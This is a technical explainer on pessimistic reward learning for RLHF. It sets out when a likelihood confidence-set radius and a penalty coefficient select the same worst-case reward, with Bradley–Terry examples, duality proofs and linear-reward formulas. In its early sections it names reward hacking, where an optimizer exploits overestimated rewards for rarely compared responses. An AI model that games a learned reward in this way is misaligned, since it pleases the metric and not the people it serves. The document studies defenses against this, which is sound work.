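# Confidence-set radius and penalty coefficient in pessimistic reward learning from preferences

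## Log-likelihood constraints and penalties on a learned reward

Pessimistic reward learning trains a system on human judgements while limiting its reliance on the reward learned from them. It is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a procedure for tuning language models after pretraining. In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a statistical model turns the comparisons into a numerical reward, and an optimizer adjusts the system (the "policy") to earn a high reward. The pessimistic variant scores each candidate policy under the least favourable reward that still fits the comparisons reasonably well.

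To require that a reward fit the preference data tolerably well, a designer must choose a number. It can be the radius of a confidence set, which limits how far the reward's log-likelihood may fall below that of the best fit, or a penalty coefficient, which sets the penalty for each unit of that shortfall. Swapping one for the other takes a line of algebra, but it is not obvious when the swap is harmless.

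### Preference data and the best-fitting reward

A preference dataset holds N records, each with a prompt, two responses and the annotator's choice between them. The usual model of that choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a score r, and that the annotator prefers a to b with probability

P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function.

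With a gap of 0, a is chosen 50% of the time; with a gap of 1, about 73%; and with a gap of 3, about 95%.

The log-likelihood of a candidate reward measures how well it fits the data. It is the sum, over all N records, of the logarithm of the probability that the reward gives to the annotator's actual choice. Logarithms are natural throughout. The maximum-likelihood reward, r̂, has the highest log-likelihood in the class under consideration, such as all linear functions of some features or all functions a given neural network can express. If annotators compared a and b 100 times and chose a 60 times, the gap between the rewards r̂ gives to a and b is log(60/40), or about 0.41. If a had won every time, the likelihood would keep rising as the gap widened and no best fit would exist, which is one reason theorists assume bounded rewards.

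Real annotators may not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the fit then approaches the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real preference probabilities. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Each pair is weighted by how often it appears in the data, so pairs that nobody compared have no effect.

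A policy can go wrong when the comparisons don't determine the reward of some responses. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The dataset is a single comparison, which a won against b. The log-likelihood depends only on r(a) − r(b), so a reward that ranks c highest can fit exactly as well as one that ranks it lowest. If the fitted reward ranks c highest, a policy that maximizes it will produce c. The original example concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The starting model gives c a probability of 0.1, and one valid DPO solution raises it to 0.5.

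Sparse data causes a milder form of the same problem as missing data. Reward estimates for rarely compared responses are noisy, and an optimizer searching over many responses tends to choose ones whose rewards are overestimated. Researchers call this overoptimization, or reward hacking.

### Why a baseline policy comes in

The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in reward, so adding 10 to every response's score changes no probability. The added constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a record answer the same prompt. Statisticians who want a unique set of scores impose a convention. For instance, *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the scores to sum to zero.

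Pessimism has a particular reason to care. If the worst case were simply the lowest expected reward of the policy, the minimizer could push every score down by the same amount, lose no likelihood at all, and make every policy look bad together. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore subtract the expected reward of a reference distribution, and Liu and colleagues do the same with what they call a baseline policy. The result is the relative value:

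V(π, r) = (expected r of responses from π) − (expected r of responses from the baseline).

Both expectations are taken over the same prompts, so any constant added to the reward cancels. A policy identical to the baseline has relative value zero under every reward, so minimizing over rewards cannot lower its relative value.

The choice of baseline can change the worst case. Zhan and colleagues recommend one of the two distributions that produced the compared responses. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the dataset. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define their worst case without a baseline, over rewards between 0 and a maximum. If such a class permits shifts, the minimizer lowers all the scores equally until the lowest is zero, so the worst outcome under each reward becomes the baseline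 by default.

### The two inner problems

The excess loss of a reward r is the log-likelihood it gives up relative to the best fit:

Λ(r) = log-likelihood of r̂ − log-likelihood of r.

The excess loss Λ(r) is a sum over all N comparisons, is never negative, and is zero at r̂. In the example with 60 wins out of 100, the reward that rates a and b equally has an excess loss of about 2.01, so the data are e^2.01, or about 7.5, times as probable under r̂ as under that reward. The confidence set of radius ζ contains every reward r in the class with Λ(r) ≤ ζ.

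For a given policy, the worst-case reward solves one of two minimizations, and each sits inside a maximization over policies:

| | Constraint | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Inner problem, π given | minimize V(π, r) subject to Λ(r) ≤ ζ | minimize V(π, r) + λΛ(r) |
| Whole problem | max over π of min over {r : Λ(r) ≤ ζ} of V(π, r) | max over π of min over r of [V(π, r) + λΛ(r)] |
| Set in advance | the loss allowed, ζ | the price of a unit of loss, λ |
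| Free to vary with the policy | the value that one more unit of loss would remove | the loss that the minimizer accepts |

The order of maximization and minimization matters because the minimization over rewards is done separately for each policy, so each policy has its own worst-case reward. The last row shows the main difficulty. The constraint fixes the radius but lets the corresponding penalty coefficient vary with the policy, and the penalty does the reverse.

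A large λ acts like a small ζ, since both keep the reward close to the best fit. Setting λ = 0 ignores the data, as does a radius large enough to include the whole reward class. Even ζ = 0 offers some protection, because it admits every reward that ties for the best fit. In the three-response example, those rewards can give c any value within the bounds, so a policy that relies on c is evaluated with c at its lowest allowed value, at no loss of likelihood. Any positive λ has the same effect there. The two formulations differ on rewards with lower likelihood than the best fit, which with real data are most of the rewards in the class.

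Zhan and colleagues use both a constraint and a penalty. Their main algorithm, FREEHAND, uses the constraint, and their guarantee applies to that version. They describe the constrained problem as computationally hard in general, so an appendix replaces the constraint with a penalty in the objective, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier. Gradient steps then update the policy to increase the objective and the reward to decrease it. Each reward step needs only one response from the policy, one from the reference distribution and one recorded comparison. The appendix gives no rule for choosing the multiplier that corresponds to a given radius.

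### Choosing the radius

The radius ζ has a statistical meaning that the penalty coefficient lacks. If the confidence set contains the true reward r*, a policy's worst-case value over the set is a lower bound on its true relative value. The best fit always matches the observed data at least as well as r* does, because it has adapted to the noise. So ζ must be at least Λ(r*), the size of that overfit, with high probability.

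For a regular parametric model, ζ can be set using Wilks's theorem of 1938. As *Wilks' theorems in the β-model* (2022) restates it, twice the log-likelihood ratio approaches a chi-squared distribution as the sample grows, provided the number of parameters stays fixed. The degrees of freedom equal the number of parameters that the hypothesis specifies. For the true reward r*, 2Λ(r*) is therefore approximately chi-squared, and ζ should be half the quantile at the chosen confidence level. With one free parameter, the 95% quantile is 3.84, which gives ζ ≈ 1.92. At the same level, ζ is about 3.00 for two parameters, 9.15 for ten and 62.2 for a hundred. The count excludes the arbitrary constant in the reward, so three responses to a single prompt have two free parameters.

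In the example with 60 wins, a radius of 1.92 admits reward gaps from about 0.01 to 0.81. It narrowly excludes equal rewards, whose excess loss is 2.01.

These figures don't depend on the number of comparisons, N, so a radius of 1.92 on the summed log-likelihood applies to a hundred comparisons or a hundred thousand. The set still shrinks as data accumulate, because the log-likelihood of every wrong reward falls further below the maximum.

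A radius of 1.92 is enough to bound the relative value of one policy fixed before anyone saw the data, however many parameters the reward has, because the hypothesis constrains only a single number. But an optimizer picks its policy from a huge set after seeing the data, so the safe choice is a radius that covers the whole reward, computed from the full number of parameters.

The chi-squared rule becomes unreliable when the parameters are numerous relative to the data:

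- Yan, Li and colleagues (2012), in *High-dimensional Wilks phenomena in the Bradley-Terry model*, found that something close to it survives for some hypotheses as the number p of tested parameters grows. Twice the excess loss is then roughly normal with mean p and variance 2p. At p = 100 this puts the radius at 61.6, very near the chi-squared figure.
- With a growing number of items but only a few scores under test, *Wilks' theorems in the β-model* reports a Bradley–Terry case that follows neither a chi-squared distribution nor a rescaled one. Yet *Likelihood ratio tests in random graph models with increasing dimensions* (2023) recovers the chi-squared limit when the hypothesis is only that those few scores are equal.
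- For logistic regression in which parameters and observations grow in proportion, the limit in *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression* (2017) is a rescaled chi-squared, so the textbook cutoff no longer has its advertised coverage.
- The nonparametric model in *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (2026) has another limiting distribution altogether, though one with known quantiles.

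A neural reward model with far more parameters than comparisons sits outside the fixed-dimension theorem, and 1.92 has no special standing there.

For general classes, theorists use a cruder argument that holds at any sample size. For any fixed reward r, the ratio of the data's probability under r to its probability under r* has expectation 1 when r* is true. By Markov's inequality, the ratio exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. If the class has M rewards, allowing each a failure probability of δ/M covers them all at once, and the radius becomes log(M/δ). For a thousand rewards at 95% confidence, this gives ζ ≈ 9.9.

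Zhan and colleagues extend this to infinite classes by replacing M with a bracketing number, the number of narrow bands needed to enclose every preference model in the class. Their radius is an unspecified constant times log(bracketing number/δ). For linear rewards with d features, the logarithm of the bracketing number grows like d log N.

Explicit constants are available for linear rewards, but they can be large. *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits* (2024) bounds the radius, and *Best Arm Identification in Generalized Linear Bandits via Hybrid Feedback* (2026) applies the result to data that include pairwise comparisons. The radius is at most log(1/δ) + d·log(max{e, 2eSL/d}), where S bounds the size of the parameter vector and L bounds how fast the summed loss can change. With ten parameters, S = 5 and a thousand comparisons (so that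 L is at most 2,000), this comes to about 89, compared with 9.15 from the chi-squared rule. The difference is partly due to a stronger guarantee, since the bound holds at every sample size simultaneously.

For general classes with rewards between −S and S, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, give the radius

5/2 + 60(2S + 1)·log(M(e + log(1 + t))/δ),

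where t is the round of data collection and M is now a covering number, again a count of effectively distinct members. Put in S = 1, a thousand well-separated rewards, δ = 0.05 and a thousand comparisons, and the answer is about 2,190. No reward in that class can lose more than 2 units per comparison, or 2,000 in all, so the "confidence set" would be the entire class. Constants of this kind serve proofs about growth rates, and nobody should read them as recommended settings.

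Some works instead use an ellipsoid around the maximum-likelihood parameter. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses one whose squared radius includes a factor κ, the inverse of the logistic curve's slope where it is flattest. Ben Yahmed and colleagues give κ as roughly e^(2S), which is above 22,000 for S = 5. The radii above for log-likelihood sets don't include this factor, because the likelihood also flattens where the curve does.

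All of this assumes that the reward class contains the true reward r* and that the Bradley–Terry model holds. If either assumption fails, there may be no r* for the confidence set to contain.

### One notation for several papers

The same letters do different jobs across this literature, β above all:

| Work | Symbol | Role in that work | Equivalent here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, main algorithm | ζ | limit on summed log-likelihood lost | ζ |
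| Zhan and colleagues, appendix | β | multiplies the summed log-likelihood | λ = β |
| Liu and colleagues | η | multiplies the relative value; the loss is an average | λ = 1/(ηN) |
| Liu and colleagues | β | weight of a KL term on the policy | none in the inner problem |
| Pace and colleagues | β_R | limit on average log-likelihood lost | ζ = Nβ_R |
| Ben Yahmed and colleagues | β_t(δ) | limit on summed log-likelihood lost | ζ = β_t(δ) |
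| Yan and colleagues | Λ | the likelihood ratio itself | excess loss = −log Λ |

In their inner problem, Liu and colleagues minimize ηV(π, r) plus the average loss, which is the summed loss divided by N. Dividing this objective by η doesn't change the minimizer and gives V(π, r) plus 1/(ηN) times the summed loss. The summed loss differs from Λ(r) only by a constant, so their η corresponds to λ = 1/(ηN). A larger η therefore means a smaller λ and more pessimism, and if η stays fixed, λ shrinks as the dataset grows.

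Their objective also subtracts a KL divergence between the policy and the reference model it started from. This term contains π but not r, so it affects which policy the outer maximization selects but does not change the worst-case reward for any given policy.

### When are the two the same?

In the earlier example, where a beat b in 60 of 100 comparisons, suppose the baseline always answers b. A policy that always answers a then has a relative value equal to the gap r(a) − r(b). With ζ = 1.92, its worst-case gap is about 0.01, and a penalty with λ ≈ 0.102 selects the same reward. For a policy that answers a only half the time, the constraint still gives a gap of 0.01, but the penalty with the same λ gives a gap of about 0.21, with an excess loss of only 0.49. Lowering the gap reduces this policy's relative value by half as much, so the penalized minimum occurs at a smaller excess loss.

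For a given class, dataset and radius ζ, the constrained and penalized problems could be equivalent in three senses. The first requires that, for one particular policy π, some λ makes the penalized problem select the same worst-case reward as the constraint. The second is stricter and requires a single λ that does this for every policy the optimizer might visit, which the example above rules out. The third requires agreement only at the policy that solves the constrained max–min problem, but one must also show that the penalized problem, run from the start with that λ, ends at the same policy.

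## Convex reward classes: when a coefficient matches a radius

A designer who has already picked a penalty coefficient λ can always find out which radius it amounts to for a given policy π. Let r_λ be a reward that minimizes V(π, r) + λΛ(r), with λ ≥ 0. Its excess loss, Λ(r_λ), is the implied radius. Now take any reward r in the class whose excess loss is no larger than that:

V(π, r_λ) + λΛ(r_λ) ≤ V(π, r) + λΛ(r) ≤ V(π, r) + λΛ(r_λ).

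The left inequality holds because r_λ minimizes the penalized objective. The right one holds because Λ(r) ≤ Λ(r_λ). Cancelling the common term leaves V(π, r_λ) ≤ V(π, r), so r_λ is a worst-case reward for the confidence set whose radius is the excess loss of r_λ.

This is a theorem from Everett (1963), *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, applied here to rewards. Everett's method for dividing limited resources among activities replaces the fixed limit on each resource with a penalty per unit used. In the reward problem, the resource is log-likelihood and λ is the penalty per unit. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, restate the theorem for arbitrary functions and an arbitrary set, so the reward class could be a list of ten candidates or everything a neural network can express.

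Everett called the method "fail-safe", meaning that it may fail to find a solution, but any solution it finds is correct. Charnes and Cooper (1965) disputed the label. They described simple problems with a nonconvex objective where every penalized problem is easy to solve, but there is no apparent way to combine the answers into a decent approximation for the original budget. Their objection does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees a solution only for the budget that the penalized solution happens to use.

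### Searching for the coefficient

For a fixed policy, the implied radius never rises as λ rises. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards selected at coefficients λ₁ < λ₂. At its own coefficient, each reward's penalized objective is at least as good as the other's. Adding the two inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(Λ(r₂) − Λ(r₁)) ≤ 0, so Λ(r₂) ≤ Λ(r₁). A designer who wants a particular radius can therefore try a coefficient, measure the resulting excess loss, and raise λ if the loss is too large or lower λ if it is too small.

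In the earlier example, a wins 60 of 100 comparisons, and the policy that always answers a has relative value r(a) − r(b). For this policy, coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 have implied radii of 8.11, 2.01 and 0.51, so the coefficient for a radius of 1.92 lies between 0.1 and 0.2.

Brooks and Geoffrion choose the next trial value of λ by solving a linear program over the solutions found so far. With one constraint, this means drawing a line between the two solutions on either side of the target. The selected gap is 0 at λ = 0.1 and about 0.20 at λ = 0.2. The line between them falls by 0.20 over 1.50 units of excess loss, and its steepness gives the next value, λ ≈ 0.133. The linear program also returns a mixture of the two solutions, which here puts 94% of the weight on the gap of 0 and gives an average gap of 0.012. The exact worst case at radius 1.92 is 0.009. Brooks and Geoffrion note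 that such mixtures converge to the true solution for problems with a bounded convex set and suitably convex functions.

Numerical error affects the value and the radius differently. If an optimizer stops with a penalized objective ε above the minimum, the same two inequalities show that the value of its reward is within ε of the worst case among rewards with no more excess loss. But that excess loss may be far from the one intended. In the example with λ ≈ 0.102, stopping within 0.01 of the minimum allows an excess loss anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.9, while the exact minimizer's is 1.92. Anyone who reports an implied radius should compute it from the reward the optimizer found.

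### The worst-case value as a function of the radius

Starting from a radius and asking for the coefficient is harder. Lecture notes by Sagnol (2019), in *Convex Optimization*, describe the penalized problem as closely related to a constrained one "for some constant α", and everything depends on whether the constant one has in mind is among those that a penalty can reach. Write the worst-case value as a function of the radius:

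W(π, ζ) = the minimum of V(π, r) over rewards with Λ(r) ≤ ζ.

A larger radius ζ admits more rewards, so W never increases as ζ grows. The curvature of W determines which radii a penalty coefficient can match, and a convex reward class gives W the curvature needed for this matching.

A class is convex if it contains every weighted average αr₁ + (1 − α)r₂ of its members r₁ and r₂, with α between 0 and 1. The set of all functions with values between 0 and 1 and the set of linear rewards whose parameter vector has bounded length are both convex. Liu and colleagues give linear and Lipschitz-continuous classes as examples (a Lipschitz-continuous reward changes at a limited rate as its input changes).

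The set of reward functions must be convex, and a convex set of network weights does not guarantee this. Representing the average of two neural networks' outputs usually takes a bigger network, and averaging their weights produces a different function. Zhan and colleagues expect their penalized algorithm to be used with neural networks, so the results below don't automatically apply to it.

Proving that W is convex takes two more facts. First, the relative value is linear in the reward because it is a difference of expectations. Second, the excess loss is convex in the reward because, apart from a constant, it is a sum over comparisons of the convex function log(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.

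Now let r₁ and r₂ be worst-case rewards for radii ζ₁ and ζ₂. Their average αr₁ + (1 − α)r₂ is in the class, and its excess loss is at most αζ₁ + (1 − α)ζ₂. Its relative value is αW(π, ζ₁) + (1 − α)W(π, ζ₂). The worst case at the averaged radius is at least as low as this, so

W(π, αζ₁ + (1 − α)ζ₂) ≤ αW(π, ζ₁) + (1 − α)W(π, ζ₂),

and W is convex in ζ. For a convex class, the first units of permitted loss therefore do the most damage to a policy's value, and later units do less.

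A picture from Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* shows when a coefficient matches a radius. Each reward is a point, with excess loss on the horizontal axis and relative value on the vertical. The graph of W runs along the lower left edge of this cloud of points. Penalizing at rate λ selects the reward where a line of slope −λ, slid upward from below, first touches the cloud. If the edge is convex, some such line touches it at each radius above zero. In a nonconvex class the edge can have a dent, and no line reaches the points inside it, so a matching coefficient may not exist.

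### The matching coefficient is a slope

The lines in the picture must not be vertical, since a vertical line would mean an infinite coefficient. Slater's condition rules this out. It asks for at least one point that satisfies the constraint with room to spare. For a convex problem that meets it, Boyd and Vandenberghe state that a best multiplier exists and that the bound it gives equals the constrained minimum. Every radius above zero passes the test at once, because the maximum-likelihood reward r̂ has an excess loss of zero. (Formally the point must lie in the relative interior of the class. If r̂ sits on the edge, mixing in a little of some interior reward moves it inside while keeping the excess loss below ζ.)

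The result for rewards also has a short direct proof, derived here from the convexity of W, which works even for classes with infinitely many dimensions. Suppose the class is closed and bounded, so that the minima exist, and fix ζ > 0. A convex function of one variable has a supporting line at any interior point of its range, which here means a number λ with

W(π, ζ′) ≥ W(π, ζ) − λ(ζ′ − ζ) for every ζ′ ≥ 0.

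Since W never rises with the radius, some such λ is zero or positive. Every reward r satisfies V(π, r) ≥ W(π, Λ(r)), because r belongs to the confidence set of radius Λ(r). Putting ζ′ = Λ(r) into the supporting line gives

V(π, r) + λΛ(r) ≥ W(π, ζ) + λζ.

The worst-case reward of radius ζ has a relative value of W(π, ζ) and an excess loss of at most ζ, so its penalized objective is at most the right-hand side. No reward has a penalized objective below the right-hand side, so the worst-case reward also minimizes the penalized objective for this λ, which is the matching coefficient.

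For any class and any coefficient λ, the penalized minimum minus λζ is a lower bound on W(π, ζ). This is called weak duality. When the class is convex and λ is the matching coefficient, the same line shows that the bound equals W(π, ζ), so the duality gap is zero, which is called strong duality.

Where W has a well-defined slope at ζ, the matching coefficient is minus that slope: λ = −∂W(π, ζ)/∂ζ. It measures how much relative value the policy loses in the worst case for each further unit of log-likelihood that the designer is willing to give up. In the 60-out-of-100 example, the matching coefficients work out as follows:

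| Radius ζ | Worst-case gap r(a) − r(b) | λ for a policy that always answers a | λ for a policy that answers a half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.454 | 0.227 |
| 1.92 | 0.01 | 0.102 | 0.051 |
| 5 | −0.23 | 0.063 | 0.032 |

The supporting line also gives a maximum loss in worst-case value when the radius grows and a minimum gain when it shrinks, an asymmetry Boyd and Vandenberghe point out for constrained problems generally. Increasing the radius from 1.92 to 5 can lower the always-a policy's worst-case value by at most 3.08 × 0.102, or about 0.32; the actual loss is 0.24. Reducing the radius from 1.92 to 0.1 must raise the value by at least 0.19; the actual gain is 0.30.

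### What the coefficient depends on

Because λ is a slope of W, anything that reshapes W changes λ, and the policy does so most directly. A policy that follows π with probability p and otherwise answers as the baseline does has relative value pV(π, r) under every reward, so its curve W and its matching coefficient are both p times those of π. This is why the last column of the table is half the one beside it. At p = 0 the policy is the baseline, and λ = 0 matches every radius.

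For policies that differ from the baseline in other ways, the coefficient depends on which rewards the policy's value is sensitive to. When a policy relies on responses that were compared often, its worst-case value falls slowly as the radius grows. The coefficient is higher for a policy that relies on rarely compared responses, because a small loss of likelihood then allows a large change in reward. The coefficient therefore depends on which pairs the dataset contains as well as on its size.

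Increasing the number of comparisons while keeping the proportions fixed isolates the effect of sample size. With 600 wins out of 1,000, every excess loss is ten times as large as before. At a radius of 1.92, the worst-case gap is now 0.28, and the matching coefficient for the always-a policy falls from 0.102 to 0.033, a factor of about 3.1. This factor is close to √10 because the excess loss rises roughly with the square of the distance from a best fit in the interior of the class. Where this quadratic approximation holds, λ is roughly proportional to 1/√(Nζ). For linear rewards with a quadratic loss, the relation is exact.

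With η fixed, ten times the data would cut Liu and colleagues' coefficient, 1/(ηN), tenfold. Keeping the radius at 1.92 would require only a threefold cut, so the implied radius for this policy would grow with the dataset.

### Slack constraints, zero radii and ties

Suppose the class allows only gaps between −1 and 1. The worst gap for the always-a policy is then −1, with an excess loss of about 24.0. Any larger radius leaves the constraint slack, and the matching coefficient is zero. When the radius equals this excess loss, W has a kink and every λ from 0 to 0.030 is a matching coefficient, so halving λ from 0.030 to 0.015 would not change the selected reward.

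Without a bound on the gaps, small coefficients fail in another way. As the gap falls toward minus infinity, each further unit lowers the log-likelihood by close to 60 units, one for each comparison that a won. If λ is below 1/60, the penalty grows more slowly than the relative value falls, so the penalized problem has no minimum. The constrained problem still has one because every finite radius limits the gap.

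At the other end, ζ = 0 fails Slater's condition because no reward has negative excess loss. Lowering the best-fitting gap by a small amount t reduces the always-a policy's value by t but the log-likelihood by only about 12t². For any finite λ, t exceeds 12λt² when t is small enough, so no finite coefficient selects the best fit itself. As ζ goes to zero, the matching coefficient grows without limit, roughly as 1/√(48ζ) in this example.

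This growth requires a direction in which the policy's value falls while the log-likelihood stays flat to first order. There may be no such direction if the best fit lies on the boundary of the class. Suppose a had won all 100 comparisons and the class capped the gap at 2. The best fit would be a gap of 2, and reducing the gap would lower the log-likelihood to first order. Any λ of about 0.084 or more would then select the best fit exactly, so the matching coefficient would stay finite even at ζ = 0.

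More than one reward can minimize the penalized objective. In a convex class with λ > 0, two tied minimizers must assign the same reward gap to every pair that annotators compared. Otherwise, the average of the two rewards would have the average of their values but a loss strictly below the average of their losses, so it would be better than both. Tied rewards therefore have the same excess loss, and for a given policy each positive λ implies a single radius. The tied rewards can still disagree about pairs that nobody compared.

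Such disagreement can affect training. In the earlier example with three responses, only a and b are compared. If the policy and the baseline never produce c, its reward affects neither the policy's relative value nor the excess loss, so both the constraint and the penalty leave it undetermined. One solver may return a reward that puts c at the bottom of the allowed range, and another may put it at the top. A policy updated against the second reward will start producing c, and c's low possible reward enters the worst case only after that.

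When λ = 0, the penalized problem does not use the data, so more rewards can tie as minimizers. It may return one outside the confidence set even when another lies inside it.

### The full problem over policies

So far the policy has stayed fixed. The constrained problem actually asks for the policy with the highest W(π, ζ). Write G(π, λ) for the penalized minimum, that is, the lowest value of V(π, r) + λΛ(r) over the class. For a convex class and ζ > 0, strong duality holds separately at each policy:

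W(π, ζ) = the maximum over λ ≥ 0 of [G(π, λ) − λζ].

Maximizing both sides over π gives

max over π of W(π, ζ) = max over π and λ ≥ 0 jointly of [G(π, λ) − λζ].

Two maximizations in a row are one joint maximization, so the derivation never exchanges the maximum over policies with the minimum over rewards. The policy class can therefore have any shape, provided the maximum exists. Liu and colleagues do exchange the two, for a different purpose.

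The coefficient λ is maximized here because the constraint restricts the reward. Each λ gives a lower bound on the policy's worst-case value, and the best λ gives the tightest one, so the policy and λ are both chosen to maximize the same objective. When the constraint is on the policy instead, the multiplier is usually chosen to minimize the objective that the policy is chosen to maximize.

Let π* be a constrained optimum and λ* its matching coefficient. The pair (π*, λ*) jointly maximizes G(π, λ) − λζ. With λ fixed at λ*, the term λ*ζ is constant, so π* maximizes G(π, λ*) over policies and is therefore also an optimum of the penalized problem with coefficient λ*.

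Any other policy π′ that ties with π* in maximizing G at λ* also solves the constrained problem. Weak duality gives W(π′, ζ) ≥ G(π′, λ*) − λ*ζ, and the right-hand side equals the constrained optimum. The converse can fail, because a second constrained optimum with a different matching coefficient need not solve the penalized problem at λ*.

Adding the KL term of Liu and colleagues to both problems removes the ties among policies. The term doesn't depend on the reward, so the proof still holds with it subtracted from both sides. For each λ, G is concave because it is a minimum of functions that are linear in the policy's probabilities. Subtracting a positive multiple of the KL divergence makes the objective strictly concave, so if the policy class is convex, only one policy can be optimal on the prompts that occur. A penalized run with λ* that reaches the optimum therefore produces the constrained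 policy.

The example shows how the two problems can respond to their settings when there are ties. In the version without the KL term, the policy answers a with probability p and b otherwise. The worst-case gap is positive when the radius is below about 2.0136, so the constrained optimum is p = 1. Above that threshold the gap is negative, and the optimum is p = 0, the baseline. At the threshold the gap is zero and every p is optimal.

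With the penalty, by contrast, p changes gradually with the coefficient λ. Every coefficient of 0.1 or more gives p = 1, and below that the optimum is p = 10λ, so λ = 0.09 gives 90% and λ = 0.05 gives 50%. The implied radius at the final policy is 2.01 for all positive coefficients up to 0.1. A designer who set a radius of 1.92 could reproduce p = 1 with the matching coefficient of 0.102 or any larger one. A coefficient of 0.05 would give an even split between a and b, which is optimal in the constrained problem only at the threshold radius.

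When λ is also a variable, V(π, r) + λΛ(r) − λζ is linear in the policy's probabilities and λ together for each fixed reward. Its minimum over rewards is therefore jointly concave, so every local maximum is global. This holds for a convex set of policies represented by their probabilities, but not in general for a search over neural-network weights. Pearsall (1971), in *A Lagrange Multiplier Method for Certain Constrained Min-Max Problems*, introduced mixed strategies when modifying Everett's method for constrained min–max problems. A convex reward class already contains mixtures of its members, and a mixture of policies is itself a policy whenever the policy class permits mixing.

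Choosing λ before training is difficult because λ* is minus the slope of W(π*, ζ) with respect to the radius, and π* is not yet known. For a policy halfway in probability between the baseline and π*, the coefficient that matches the designer's chosen radius is λ*/2, so a run that holds λ* from the start implies a smaller radius at that policy than the designer chose.

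## Linear rewards: an exact formula for the coefficient

When the reward is linear in fixed features, the matching coefficient depends on the policy through a single number. A linear reward gives response y to prompt x the score θ·φ(x, y), where φ is a known list of d features and θ holds their weights. In a language model, φ is usually the output of the last layer, which the reward model turns into one score.

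Let g be the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus that of the baseline's, so that V(π, r) = θ·g. Let z be the difference in features between the two responses of a recorded comparison. If the best fit gives one response a probability p of winning, the loss on that pair has curvature p(1 − p) along z. That is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.0099 for a 99-to-1 pair. Averaging p(1 − p)zzᵀ over the N comparisons gives a matrix H, and near the maximum-likelihood parameter θ̂

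Λ(θ) ≈ (N/2)·uᵀHu, with u = θ − θ̂.

The length of a step u in the metric H is √(uᵀHu). A step is long if it changes the reward gaps of many recorded pairs. The policy's feature difference g has length s = √(gᵀH⁻¹g) in the inverse metric. This length is large when the policy differs from the baseline in ways that the comparisons rarely tested.

### Deriving the two charges

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a step of length ℓ can lower θ·g by at most sℓ, and a step of that length along −H⁻¹g lowers it by exactly sℓ. Both inner problems therefore move the reward in the same direction and differ only in the length of the step.

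Under the constraint, (N/2)ℓ² ≤ ζ, so the longest permitted step is √(2ζ/N). The worst-case value is

W(π, ζ) = V(π, r̂) − s√(2ζ/N).

Under the penalty, a step of length ℓ changes the objective by −sℓ + (λN/2)ℓ². This is lowest at ℓ = s/(λN), where the objective is

V(π, r̂) − s²/(2λN).

The excess loss of the selected reward is (N/2)ℓ², so the implied radius of a fixed coefficient is s²/(2λ²N). Setting the two step lengths equal gives the matching coefficient:

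λ = s/√(2ζN).

Differentiating W with respect to ζ gives the same answer with a minus sign, as it must if λ is a slope.

So the constraint subtracts an amount proportional to s from a policy's estimated relative value, while the penalty subtracts an amount proportional to s². In large samples, s/√N is the standard error of that estimate. A radius ζ subtracts √(2ζ) standard errors, so ζ = 1.92 gives the usual 1.96. A coefficient λ subtracts the squared standard error divided by 2λ. The reward selected under the penalty puts the policy's value s/(λ√N) standard errors below the estimate, and this number grows in proportion to the standard error.

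At the matching coefficient, the penalized score exceeds the constrained score by λζ, which is half of how much the selected reward lowers the policy's value.

Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets*, rewrite the constrained problem in this way for rewards that the learner observes directly, with noise. Their loss is a sum of squares, so the quadratic formula for it is exact. They also consider confidence sets of other shapes, such as boxes. The penalty is then the width of the set times a different norm of the policy's average features. For all of these shapes, the penalty stays proportional to the feature difference, because doubling a vector doubles any norm of it.

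Substituting Liu and colleagues' coefficient, 1/(ηN), gives a penalty charge of ηs²/2, which does not contain N. If H and the policy stay the same, a hundred times as many comparisons leave the penalty charge unchanged but reduce the constrained charge by a factor of ten. To hold the radius at ζ for a given policy, η would have to shrink like √(2ζ/N)/s.

### Two policies, one coefficient

Suppose there are N = 1,000 comparisons and the radius is ζ = 2, which subtracts two standard errors. Policy A has an estimated relative value of 0.30 and s = 1. Policy B has a higher estimate, 0.50, but relies on less familiar responses and has s = 3. The matching coefficient is 0.0158 for A and 0.0474 for B.

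| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated relative value | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Standard error | 0.032 | 0.095 |
| Score with ζ = 2 | 0.237 | 0.310 |
| Score with λ = 0.0158 | 0.268 | 0.215 |
| Implied radius at λ = 0.0158 | 2 | 18 |
| Score with λ = 0.0474 | 0.289 | 0.405 |
| Implied radius at λ = 0.0474 | 0.22 | 2 |

B wins under the constraint. With the coefficient matched to A, A wins, because B's feature difference is three times as large as A's and its penalty is therefore nine times as large. The reward used to evaluate B then gives it a relative value of −0.07 and makes the data about 66 million times (e^18) less probable than the best fit does. A designer who chose λ = 0.0158 after checking that it implied a radius of 2 at policy A would have rejected B based on a reward far outside the intended confidence set.

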